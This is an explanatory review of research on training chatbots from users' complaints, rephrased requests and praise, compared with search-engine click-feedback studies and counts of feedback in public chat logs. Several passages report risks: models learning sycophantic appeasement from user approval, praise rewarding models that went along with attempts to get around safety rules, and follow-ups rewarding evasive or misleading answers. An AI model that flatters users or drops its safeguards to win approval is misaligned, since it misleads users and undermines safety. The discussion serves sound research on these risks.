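# Learning from complaints, rephrased requests and praise in chatbot conversations

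## What users' replies reveal, and how a reply becomes training data

Late in the training of a chatbot built on a large language model, people, often paid, compare or score its answers, and their judgments shape much of its manner. Researchers also try to get this kind of information without asking for it, by learning from the message a user sends after an answer. That message often shows whether the answer was any good, because the user may complain, correct a mistake, rephrase the request or say thank you. Researchers look for such messages in stored conversations and train models on them. Much of the published work uses two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds about a million conversations from a site where people compare language models. WildChat, of similar size, comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the logs.

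An invented conversation shows the kinds of replies users give. A user asks a chatbot for a notice telling the neighbours that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine in the morning until noon. The chatbot replies with advice on how to write a good notice. "I need the notice itself," the user types, "two sentences I can pin up in the hall." The chatbot writes one but puts the shutoff on Thursday, and the user replies, "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday." The next version has the right day but says the water goes off at nine in the evening, and the user writes, "That's still wrong." The chatbot corrects the hour and adds a line asking residents to take the usual precautions. The user asks, "Which precautions? Do they need to fill a bucket?" The chatbot says that a bucket would be sensible and that taps should stay closed, and the user writes, "Great, thanks."

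### Five kinds of reply

The user's five replies match, in order, the five categories of feedback that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) describe in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. The paper defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last answer. Asking for the notice a second time is *Repeat or Rephrase*, where the user makes an earlier request again in the same or different words. "Tuesday, not Thursday" is *Make Aware with Correction* because it points out an error and corrects it. "That's still wrong" is *Make Aware without Correction*. The bucket question is *Ask for Clarification*, where the user asks for something the answer should have included. Thanks, praise or a plain "that's correct" is *Positive Feedback*. The other four count as negative, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues place clarification in the middle,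 because a user who asks for more detail implies that the answer was heading in the right direction.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their negative categories from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, in which Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023) looked for errors in 1,200 dialogues from six older datasets and noted what the other party did next. Those categories only covered responses to errors, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues added praise. They also removed *Ignore and Continue*, the category for users who let a mistake pass, because a user who carries on after an error looks just like a satisfied one unless someone has already marked the answer as wrong. That reason is sound, but removing the category leaves out many errors. In a later random sample, Petrak and colleagues found 58 errors, and the other party ignored 42 of them. Most of those 42 came from a single dataset of chats with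 a rather incoherent bot from 2019, so the proportion may not carry over to current systems.

Categories are useful even when the trainer only wants to know whether the user was satisfied, because without them a language model can fail to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to mark any text that revealed the user's satisfaction, without giving it categories. None of the 693 passages it marked matched those a human annotator had picked. It often marked the opening request, which comes before there is any answer to judge.

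Some messages fit more than one category. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that five of 443 hand-labelled user turns belonged in two categories, among them "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". A harder problem is that a message can look like a correction when the answer contained no mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The paper used a model to judge whether negative feedback from real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model judged that only 47.9 percent of it should.

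Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, go further by splitting each message into parts. For each part, they ask whether every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. Getting the day right on the water notice passes this test. A friendlier tone would not, because a stiff notice is still valid. They would have the model learn this preference separately and use it only where it fits. If the user had also asked for a poem, that part would have no bearing on the notice, and they would not train on it.

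### What counts as implicit

Implicit verbal feedback is a judgement of an answer that a user expresses in ordinary conversation, without being asked for a rating. All five replies about the water notice are of this kind. Some papers call it naturally occurring feedback. It lies between ratings, such as a thumbs-up or stars, which users give knowing that someone wants a verdict, and wordless behaviour, such as leaving or taking a long time to come back. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of training on human feedback, distinguishes yes-or-no verdicts, rankings and comments in free language, and notes that comments have the advantage of being how people already talk to chatbots.

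Researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" inconsistently, so comparing figures across papers can mislead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count both "that's wrong" and a rephrased request as explicit cues. They reserve "implicit" for cases such as a user who moves on to the next question without saying whether the answer was good or bad. Liu and colleagues adopted the same five categories but called all of them implicit feedback, in contrast to asking users directly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) counts corrections as explicit and disengagement as implicit. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 82 percent of follow-up messages in a WildChat sample do not explicitly convey feedback, where "explicitly" covers roughly what Liu and colleagues call implicit.

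An older usage of "implicit feedback" has little to do with what users say about an answer. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used the term for signals that included whether the user replied, how long the reply was and how cheerful it sounded. These are proxy signals, which are easy to measure and are used in place of satisfaction or quality. A chatbot can raise them in unwelcome ways. In the paper, selecting for answers likely to get a reply produced more controversial messages than selecting by any other signal tested.

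### From a conversation to a training example

Training on a conversation requires splitting it into units. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write each unit as (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, including the user's latest request, y is the chatbot's answer, and o is the user's follow-up message. The water conversation gives five such triples, which overlap because each x contains all the earlier messages. If the chatbot answers the thanks with "You're welcome" and the user doesn't reply, that answer has no o and is left out. A conversation that stops after one answer therefore gives no triples. Kleine Buening and colleagues started from a filtered subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations. About 6,000 of these had no follow-up, and the other 14,000 gave around 50,000 triples.

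In one triple, x ends with the request for two sentences to pin up, y is the notice giving the day as Thursday, and o is the user's reply, "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday." A trainer can use this triple in four ways.

The crudest is a good-or-bad label. The trainer keeps only whether o is positive or negative, marking the Thursday notice as bad and the explanation that earned the thanks as good. Answers marked good can be used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it more likely to produce similar text. Labels of both kinds can also be used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The trainer then uses those scores to guide the chatbot's training or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

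Peng and colleagues built a reward model this way from WildChat, grading user reactions from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For each answer, the model estimates the probabilities that the reaction ranks above grade 1, above grade 2 and above grade 3. The score is one plus their sum, so an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 2.5. A grade carries more information than a yes or no, but it still omits specific facts in the user's reply, such as that the water goes off on Tuesday.

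A preference pair is two answers to one request, one of them marked as better. Training on it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rephrasings provide such pairs with almost no extra work, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The user has made the same request twice and received two answers, so the trainer can rank the second above the first. This assumes that the second answer is better. In the water conversation it probably is, because a notice with the wrong day is more useful than an essay about notices, but in plenty of other conversations the chatbot will fail twice.

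For a correction like the one about Tuesday, Jin and colleagues give a model the failed answer and o, have it write a revision, and pair the revision with the original. Since a follow-up can also make an answer worse, they discard any revision that a reward model scores below the original.

The revised notice can also be used alone, as an answer for the chatbot to imitate. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, write new answers from the request, the failed answer and the complaint, and then fine-tuned smaller models on the results. The training text then includes feedback content, meaning what the user says was wrong, missing or wanted, such as Tuesday in the new notice. But the new answers also reflect the stronger model's general skill. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without the failed answer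 or the complaint.

Kleine Buening and colleagues reuse the old answer instead of generating a new one. They compute the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, once with only x in the input and once with o added. In the Thursday notice, adding o should make the token "Thursday" far less probable but barely change the probability of "water". Training then shifts the probabilities the model gives without o towards those it gives with o, which are in effect the ones it would have given had it known the user's reaction in advance.

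In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." A follow-up on another subject should teach the model nothing, and this mostly held in the cases they inspected. When a user asked for an email and then typed a multiplication, the two sets of probabilities barely differed. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the follow-up, and they warn that the guidance may be weak when a model cannot do so.

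Whichever of these a trainer chooses, they have to evaluate whether the resulting chatbot is better. Human raters are slow and expensive, so most of these studies rely at least partly on an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or chooses the better of two. LLM judges also have faults, such as favoring long answers.

### The case for the method, and three doubts

The main appeal of these messages is that people write them anyway. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M without paying anyone to label them, whereas annotated data grow only as fast as the labelling budget. Jin and colleagues argue that annotated data also record what annotators think of isolated prompts, when the aim is to learn how well an answer served a person with a task to do.

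Real use also brings variety. Jin and colleagues measured the average distance between requests and found WildChat (0.865) more diverse than two well-known annotated datasets, though only slightly more than one of them, HelpSteer2 (0.848). Variety of users seems to matter in its own right. When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced better models.

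The most mundane doubt is that software makes mistakes in finding the feedback. In a test set where a human annotator had marked 101 cases of feedback, the extraction method of Don-Yehiya and colleagues flagged 134 passages. Of these, 58 were correct and 76 were not, and the method missed 43 of the cases the annotator had marked. Some of the errors are arguable. One user asked how the model worked, got a short account, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The software classified this as a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question.

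Selection bias, the error that arises when the people or conversations that yield feedback differ from those that do not, is likely here. Someone who argues with a chatbot over a water notice may want different things from someone who gives up and writes the notice by hand. Users also have more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer. In the extracted data, negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about fifteen to one. The public logs are also skewed, since many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M had come to test models rather than to get something done.

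The third doubt, the gap between approval and quality, would remain even if detection were perfect and every user replied. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS requests whose answers drew praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the praise was encouragement to continue. Peng and colleagues found the opposite problem, users who scold a chatbot for a correct refusal. They found and relabelled only about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. Without the relabelling, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, which suggests that a small amount of misplaced disapproval can do a lot of harm.

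Users may also like an answer because it flatters or agrees with them. A chatbot trained on their reactions could then learn appeasement, which means winning approval by agreement, flattery or compliance at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Researchers mostly call this sycophancy. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

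## Search engine experiments on clicks, dwell time and repeated queries

Search engine developers faced the same problem two decades before chatbot developers did. Few users would rate results when asked, but the logs recorded every click, so researchers tried to infer from clicks which pages people found useful. Some also ran experiments that changed what users saw, which is impossible with a stored log.

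### A click as a comparison

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims trained a search ranker on clicks. He stored each search as a triple (q, r, c), where q is the query, r is the ranking the user saw and c is the set of links the user clicked. The triple resembles the (x, y, o) of chat training, except that r contains many candidate answers and y contains only one.

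Joachims argued that a click on a page is not an absolute judgment of its quality. His evidence came from an older search engine at Carnegie Mellon University that had run three ranking methods. People who judged the methods found large differences in quality, yet the average rank of the clicked links ranged only from 6.04 to 6.26. Users seem to click the best-looking links among those they see, so a poor ranking can attract clicks about as well as a good one.

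He therefore read clicks as comparisons. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If the user reads from the top, they passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, so they probably prefer 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they probably prefer 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 gives no comparison, because there was no link above it to skip. The ranker scores each page by a weighted sum of features, such as the overlap between the query and the page's title, and training adjusts the weights to put as few of these pairs as possible in the wrong order.

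About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund tried this in Striver, a search engine that pooled results from Google and four rivals. Joachims trained the ranker on 260 of their queries. He then merged its ranking with a competitor's into one list, drawing about equally from the top of each, so that users could not tell which system had supplied a link. They clicked more of the learned ranker's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The ranker had a slight advantage because it could use Google's ranking as an input. But it also beat a simple merging of all five engines, by 21 queries to 9, so pooling alone does not explain the gain. Some of what it learned was specific to this group. It favoured CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, which suited AI researchers but might not suit other users.

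### Swapping and reversing Google's results

The skipped-link argument assumes that people read from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this by tracking the eyes of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable eye data for 29 students. They tended to read downwards, but not thoroughly. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second result 83 percent of the time and the first 74 percent of the time. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

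Google may have put the better result first, or the students may have trusted it to have done so. A second phase with 22 students tested these explanations by changing the order of results for some of them before the page reached the browser. Some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None of them noticed the changes. Only six, five and five students in these groups, respectively, produced usable eye-tracking data. Separate judges ranked the result descriptions by how promising they looked.

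Searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results show the effect of position most clearly. With the normal order, students chose the more relevant result 19 times out of 20 when it was first and 2 times out of 7 when it was second. With the top two swapped, the figures were 15 of 16 and 7 of 17. When the judges rated the two results equal, 20 of the 24 single clicks across both groups went to the top one. Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the top result trust bias. The counts are small, and the statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats the clicks as independent, although a handful of students made all of them. Still, the direction of the effect is the same in every comparison.

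Reversing the page showed that students also respond to quality. They searched further down for something useful, and the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also chose worse results. Among clicks in the top five positions, the chosen result's average rank in the judges' order was 2.67 when the page was normal or swapped, and 3.27 when it was reversed. A click therefore depends partly on the other results shown, which is another reason not to treat it as an absolute grade.

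The comparison rule was much more reliable. Inferred preferences for a clicked result over a skipped one above it matched the judges' preferences 80.8 percent of the time. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 80 percent when the experimenters swapped or reversed the results.

Another rule assumed that when someone clicks one result, comes back and clicks another, the later choice is the better one. It agreed with the judges 67 percent of the time in the first phase and 47 percent in the second, slightly worse than guessing. Preference pairs from rephrased chatbot requests rest on a similar assumption, though a searcher who returns to the same list has not given the search engine any new information in between. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in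 Web Search* (2007), a later article from the same group, gives some support for comparing across attempts. It found click-based preferences reasonably accurate between result lists when users had reworded their queries.

### Position bias and the cascade model

The skipped-link rule is accurate, but it can only produce preferences that contradict the order on the page, because a link counts as skipped only if it stands above the one clicked. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a ranker trained on such pairs tends to reverse the existing order unless its designer adds a correction. In 2002 Joachims had added 50 artificial pairs per click, each placing the clicked page above a random other one. Pairs built from rephrased requests are similarly lopsided, because the later answer is always preferred.

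Using all the clicks instead means dealing with position bias, the tendency of higher results to attract more clicks whatever their quality. This happens partly because people trust the ranking and partly because many never look at the lower results.

Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested four explanations of position bias against the resulting clicks. A cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. Simple explanations fitted poorly, including the ideas that some users click the first result indiscriminately and that attention fades at a steady rate down the page.

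Suppose a user who looks at the first result clicks it with probability a, and a user who looks at the second clicks it with probability b. Under the cascade model, the first result gets a click with probability a and the second with probability (1 − a) × b. If b is 0.5, the second result gets clicks from 10 percent of users when the first result is strong (a = 0.8) and from 40 percent when it is weak (a = 0.2), even though the second page is the same in both cases.

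### Weighting clicks by the chance that anyone looked

Inverse propensity weighting, a technique from causal inference, corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on results that users were unlikely to see. The propensity is the probability that the log records a user's judgement, which in search is the probability that the user looked at the result.

Let r be 1 if a result is relevant to the user and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that the user looks at the result's position. Assume for now that users click every relevant result they look at and nothing else. A click then occurs with probability p × r. If each click counts as 1/p instead of 1, the expected count is p × r × (1/p), which equals r and no longer depends on position. Relevant results that nobody saw still count as zero, but on average the extra weight on clicks makes up for them.

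The same cancellation makes it possible to judge a new ranking from clicks on an old one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel measure a ranking by adding up the positions of all relevant results, so a lower sum is better. The log records only the clicked ones. For each of these, they divide its position in the new ranking by p for the position where the old engine showed it. The expected total of these quotients equals the true sum, provided p is above zero for every relevant result.

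Suppose a search engine shows two pages, A and B, to 200 users each. All 200 users look at A's position, and 100 click. Only 40 percent, or 80 users, look at B's position, and 50 of them click. Dividing B's 50 clicks by 0.4 gives 125, the number expected if all 200 users had looked, so B should rank above A even though A got twice as many clicks.

Click logs alone don't show how much attention each position gets. A position may get few clicks because few people look at it, or because the search engine has put weaker pages there. To tell these apart, researchers have to move results around or assume a model of how people read. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swapped the top result with one further down on a random share of searches, then compared how often users clicked the same result in the two positions. If its click rate falls from 30 percent at the top to 12 percent in the lower position,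 the lower position gets 0.4 times the attention of the top one. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying the attention estimate for every position by the same number leaves the order of the rankings unchanged. The drawback is that some users get a slightly worse page.

A behavioural model spares users this, but the accuracy of the weights then depends on the accuracy of the model. The example uses the simplest such model, in which attention depends only on position. *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models* (2024) argues that this model's assumptions are too simple for the variety of real behaviour, and adds simulated users who follow a cascade model or compare neighbouring results.

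The live test ran on a search engine for scientific articles. It used seven days of swapped results to estimate propensities and 21 days of ordinary clicks to train the ranker. The lowest estimated propensity was about 0.12, so a click at that position counted about eight times. Users then saw lists that merged results from two rankers. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, the weighted ranker won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against the same learning method without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

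Simulations in the same paper are more relevant to chat logs. Five times as many clicks improved the weighted ranker but not the unweighted one, because more data reduces random error but not bias in who or what gets recorded. On small datasets the unweighted ranker did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate the weighted one. The usual remedy is to cap the weights.

Careless clicks do little harm if users who look at a relevant result are more likely to click it than users who look at an irrelevant one, and if these rates are the same at every position. Under these conditions, the best ranking still scores highest given enough data. Trust bias violates the second condition because mistaken clicks are more common near the top. The paper therefore lets the click rates depend on position as well as relevance, which requires estimating more parameters.

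### Thirty seconds, no click, or another try

A click happens before the user has read the page, so researchers also measured later behaviour, such as dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a clicked page. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues compared such behaviour with satisfaction ratings that a browser plugin collected during people's own searches. Satisfaction correlated strongly with search activity, including clicks, dwell time and how a session ended. Many later systems adopted a cutoff from this work and treated users as satisfied with a clicked page if they stayed for at least 30 seconds.

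A single cutoff for dwell time doesn't account for what people are reading. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two counterexamples from the logs of a large search engine. Someone who looked up abdominal aortic aneurysm spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and the judges marked the click as dissatisfied. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm left satisfied after 19 seconds. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated separate distributions of dwell time for different topics, page lengths and reading levels, which predicted satisfaction significantly better. The log only gives the time until the next click or query, however, so measured dwell time can include time spent on other things, such as a phone call.

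A search that ends without a click is even harder to interpret. In the Dortmund trial, users clicked nothing on 41 of 180 test queries. Some may have given up, but others may have found what they wanted, such as the weather or the height of a mountain, in the short descriptions on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda, at Google, called this second case "good abandonment" in 2009. A system that treats every search without a click as a failure will penalise results pages that answer the question outright. Good abandonment is normal in successful chatbot conversations, because the whole answer is already on the screen.

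Reformulation, in which the user changes a query and searches again, is the search behaviour most similar to rephrasing a chatbot request. Hassan Awadallah, Shi and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *Beyond Clicks* as a predictor of search satisfaction, reasoning that only dissatisfied people try again. Makers of voice assistants later used the same signal. In their dwell time work, Kim and colleagues labelled each of 104,000 clicks as dissatisfied if a reformulated query followed and satisfied if none did. Software identified reformulations by the similarity of the two queries and the time between them.

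Kim and colleagues call these labels crude, but they helped their model predict human judges' ratings of other clicks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges saw the user's next query while they rated each click. If they also took a second attempt as a sign of failure, their ratings and the labels were partly based on the same clue. The paper also cites an experiment by Radlinski and colleagues in which rates of reformulation and abandonment were worse than merged result lists for identifying the better of two search engines. People also reformulate for reasons other than failure, for instance because they learned from the first results what to ask.

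### One answer and no alternatives

The warning about scale also applies to text replies, because a million conversations with a skewed set of users will not correct the skew. Trust bias probably carries over as well, since someone who expects a chatbot to be right has little reason to check an answer before thanking it. Text is much better than a click in one respect, because a user can write out a specific correction, such as that the water goes off on Tuesday and not on Thursday.

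The most reliable finding from search, that a click indicates a preference for the clicked result over skipped ones, does not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot usually shows one answer, so there is no skipped alternative. A complaint or a thank-you judges that answer on its own, and clicks turned out to be a poor measure of this kind of absolute judgment. The judgment also depends on what the user expected and what else they have tried. A rephrased request does produce a second answer to compare with the first, but the user had not seen both when choosing what to do.

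Inverse propensity weighting is also hard to justify in chat. In search, the chance that someone looks at a result depends mainly on its position, and experiments that swap results can measure this effect. In chat, the corresponding probability is the chance that a user with an opinion about the answer will type it. That chance depends on the opinion itself, but the weights are valid only if it depends on things the log records. Users who never comment have a propensity of zero, so no weighting can account for their opinions.

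Wordless signals can avoid some of this, because everyone who reads an answer produces them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded them for a dataset called IFLLM. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked language models questions. About ten times a second, a website logged the mouse's position and, through the webcam, estimated where the worker was looking. The dataset excludes 24 workers, mostly for poor recordings or weak summaries of their conversations, and contains 1,336 questions from 59 others. For 695 of these questions, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer.

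Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. One that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. The most useful features included how long workers spent on each answer and how far into it they read. The 64 percent is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 best features using all the data, including the test data. With all features included, accuracy was 61 percent. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

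Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had an LLM judge score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and adding mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data as well raised it by only 0.19, even though the reward model that used all three had predicted preferences most accurately.

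These gains come from showing pairs of answers on one screen, much like a results page with two entries. For workers who saw a single answer, the recordings explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their ratings, partly because the workers seldom changed their scores within a session. Chang and colleagues also asked these workers to compare each answer with the previous one, and they preferred the newer one 70 percent of the time. The two answers were usually to different questions, so this doesn't directly test rephrasing, but a general preference for the latest answer would make any method that assumes the second attempt was better look more accurate than it is.

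## Counts of complaints, rephrasings and praise in real chat logs

Training on follow-up messages is practical only if users judge the previous answer in enough of them. Researchers who counted such messages in real chat logs report rates from about one conversation in nine to more than nine messages in ten. The rates differ mostly because the researchers included different conversations and messages in their totals.

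### A third of the conversations that continue

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange. One of the researchers excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for missing detail 24 times, corrected an error 18 times and pointed one out without correcting it 13 times. The other 9 cases were positive, so negative feedback outnumbered praise by about ten to one.

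A second annotator also read the first 100 conversations, 68 of which passed the filter. The two annotators agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79 percent of the time.

The 77 conversations with feedback are 35 percent of those the researcher read, but the sample left out every conversation that ended after one answer. Only about 334,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M continued past the first answer. The extraction software found feedback in about 115,000 of them, which is 34 percent of the continuing conversations and under 12 percent of the whole collection. The software makes many mistakes, so the close match with the human count is partly luck. It also flagged 45 percent of the first 1,000 continuing conversations,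 so the start of the file, where the hand-labelled sample came from, may contain more feedback than the rest.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback has become more common as chatbots have improved. They compare their count with 100 conversations from the 2019 chatbot that Petrak and colleagues examined. Those conversations contained 11 cases of feedback, even though the bot made 48 errors. The LMSYS sample has about 41 cases per 100 conversations, not counting praise, which the older categories did not cover.

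This is weak evidence of a trend. Because Petrak and colleagues started from errors, they had no reason to record a complaint about a correct answer. Different people also did the labelling. More importantly, the 2019 bot made small talk, where someone who gets an odd reply can change the subject, whereas a user who needs working code has to say what is wrong with it. The difference may come from what people were using the chatbots for rather than from the passage of time, and data from a single old chatbot is not enough to tell which.

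### Counting every message

Liu and colleagues found feedback in most of the messages users sent after their opening request, and nearly all of it was negative. They labelled every such message in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling mistake. Two of them independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated positive from negative, and 0.60 on the full set of categories.

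| User message | LMSYS-Chat-1M: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Overall, 72 percent of the LMSYS follow-ups and 92 percent of the WildChat ones contained feedback. The LMSYS figure is so high mainly because Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Labelling every message barely changed the number of cases, from 101 in 77 conversations to 106 in 74. But the sample left out the 146 conversations without feedback, each of which had at least one follow-up message. Including them would lower the rate from 72 percent to at most 36 percent.

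The 34 WildChat conversations were randomly sampled, but they were long. All had at least two user messages, and 29 had at least four. Potts and Sudhof (2026) found in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that 63 percent of a sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations had only one user message. Long conversations have more influence on a rate per message. The 86 late messages in the table come from at most 29 conversations, so a few persistent users could account for many of them.

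The rates in the table may be too high for another reason. Liu and colleagues tested detection software on the same densely labelled conversations. Their reported scores for sorting messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither are consistent with each other only if about three-quarters of the messages contained no feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the table. In their written summary, they make a more modest claim than the table does, putting feedback at more than half of user messages in later turns.

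Conversations can become long because the answers keep failing. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports a pilot study in which conversations that participants judged to have failed had a median of four user messages, compared with two for those they judged successful. But length is a poor guide to whether any one conversation succeeded. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and reported that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate, including some citations. Nothing in the transcript showed that the participant had noticed these errors.

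### Repairs, follow-ups and fresh starts

Rates also depend on whether a request for more counts as a complaint. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied grounding, which is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. They used GPT-4o-mini to label grounding moves by users and assistants in WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and MultiWOZ, a dataset in which one person plays the assistant for another. To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated ten dialogues from each source.

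Two of the moves are close to negative feedback. In a repair, the user corrects a misunderstanding, and in a reformulation, the user puts the same request another way. Together they made up about 23 percent of user messages to language models and 7 percent of those to a human playing the assistant. The text gives 18 percent for repairs and 5 percent for reformulations, but it also calls 10.7 percent higher than the repair rate, so the two figures may be swapped. The tasks differed between the datasets, so the gap does not measure how much better people are at understanding each other.

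The 23 percent rate is far below those in the table, partly because the definitions differ. If a user reads a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?", Shaikh and colleagues label the message a follow-up and treat it as a sign that the conversation is going well. Liu and colleagues treat a user's request for labels on the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first answer fell short. Both readings are reasonable, and the annotators who checked the grounding labels also disagreed at first, largely over whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up. The choice of definition affects many messages, because early in WildChat conversations users built on the answer in 32 percent of cases and tried to fix a misunderstanding in only 12 percent.

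Users' attempts to fix a misunderstanding also cluster. In WildChat, the probability that a message was such an attempt rose from 12 to 30 percent if the user's previous message was one too, and in Bing Chat it rose from 8 to 32 percent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding. One bad answer may well lead to another, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were difficult or some users were demanding throughout a conversation.

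There is some evidence that a user's request, on its own, helps predict what the user does next. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to make this prediction without the chatbot's answer. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is weak but better than chance. Requests it rated as likely to need fixing included code pasted in without a question and a bare request to predict a football result. Complaints after such requests are partly about something no answer could have supplied.

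Some users correct a chatbot by starting a new session. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions began with a repair or rewording of an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. A trainer who splits each conversation into request, answer and follow-up would miss these corrections, because the abandoned answer would appear to have no follow-up and the new request would appear unrelated to it.

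### Which requests draw praise

Praise is rare, which would be the main problem if it mostly followed good answers to ordinary requests. To check what users had asked for before they gave feedback, Liu and colleagues sampled from each log 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew negative feedback, and 1,000 at random. They used software to find the feedback, so some requests are probably in the wrong group.

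In both logs, the requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than the random ones on Perspective API, a tool that rates text for toxicity. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests, such as the LMSYS attempts to get around safety rules. The difference in toxicity is small, however, and doesn't show how much of the praise was for going along with such requests.

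Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by grouping answers with similar text. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1 percent in WildChat. The rate was about the same whether users praised the answer, complained or did neither, so most complaints were about answers that attempted the task.

The two logs differ more in the quality of the praised requests. Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and creativity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random requests averaged 0.311, those that drew negative feedback 0.231, and those that drew praise 0.181. In WildChat, the averages were closer together and in the reverse order, with random requests at 0.314, those that drew negative feedback at 0.317, and those that drew praise at 0.331. Liu and colleagues suggest WildChat users may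 have been praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests.

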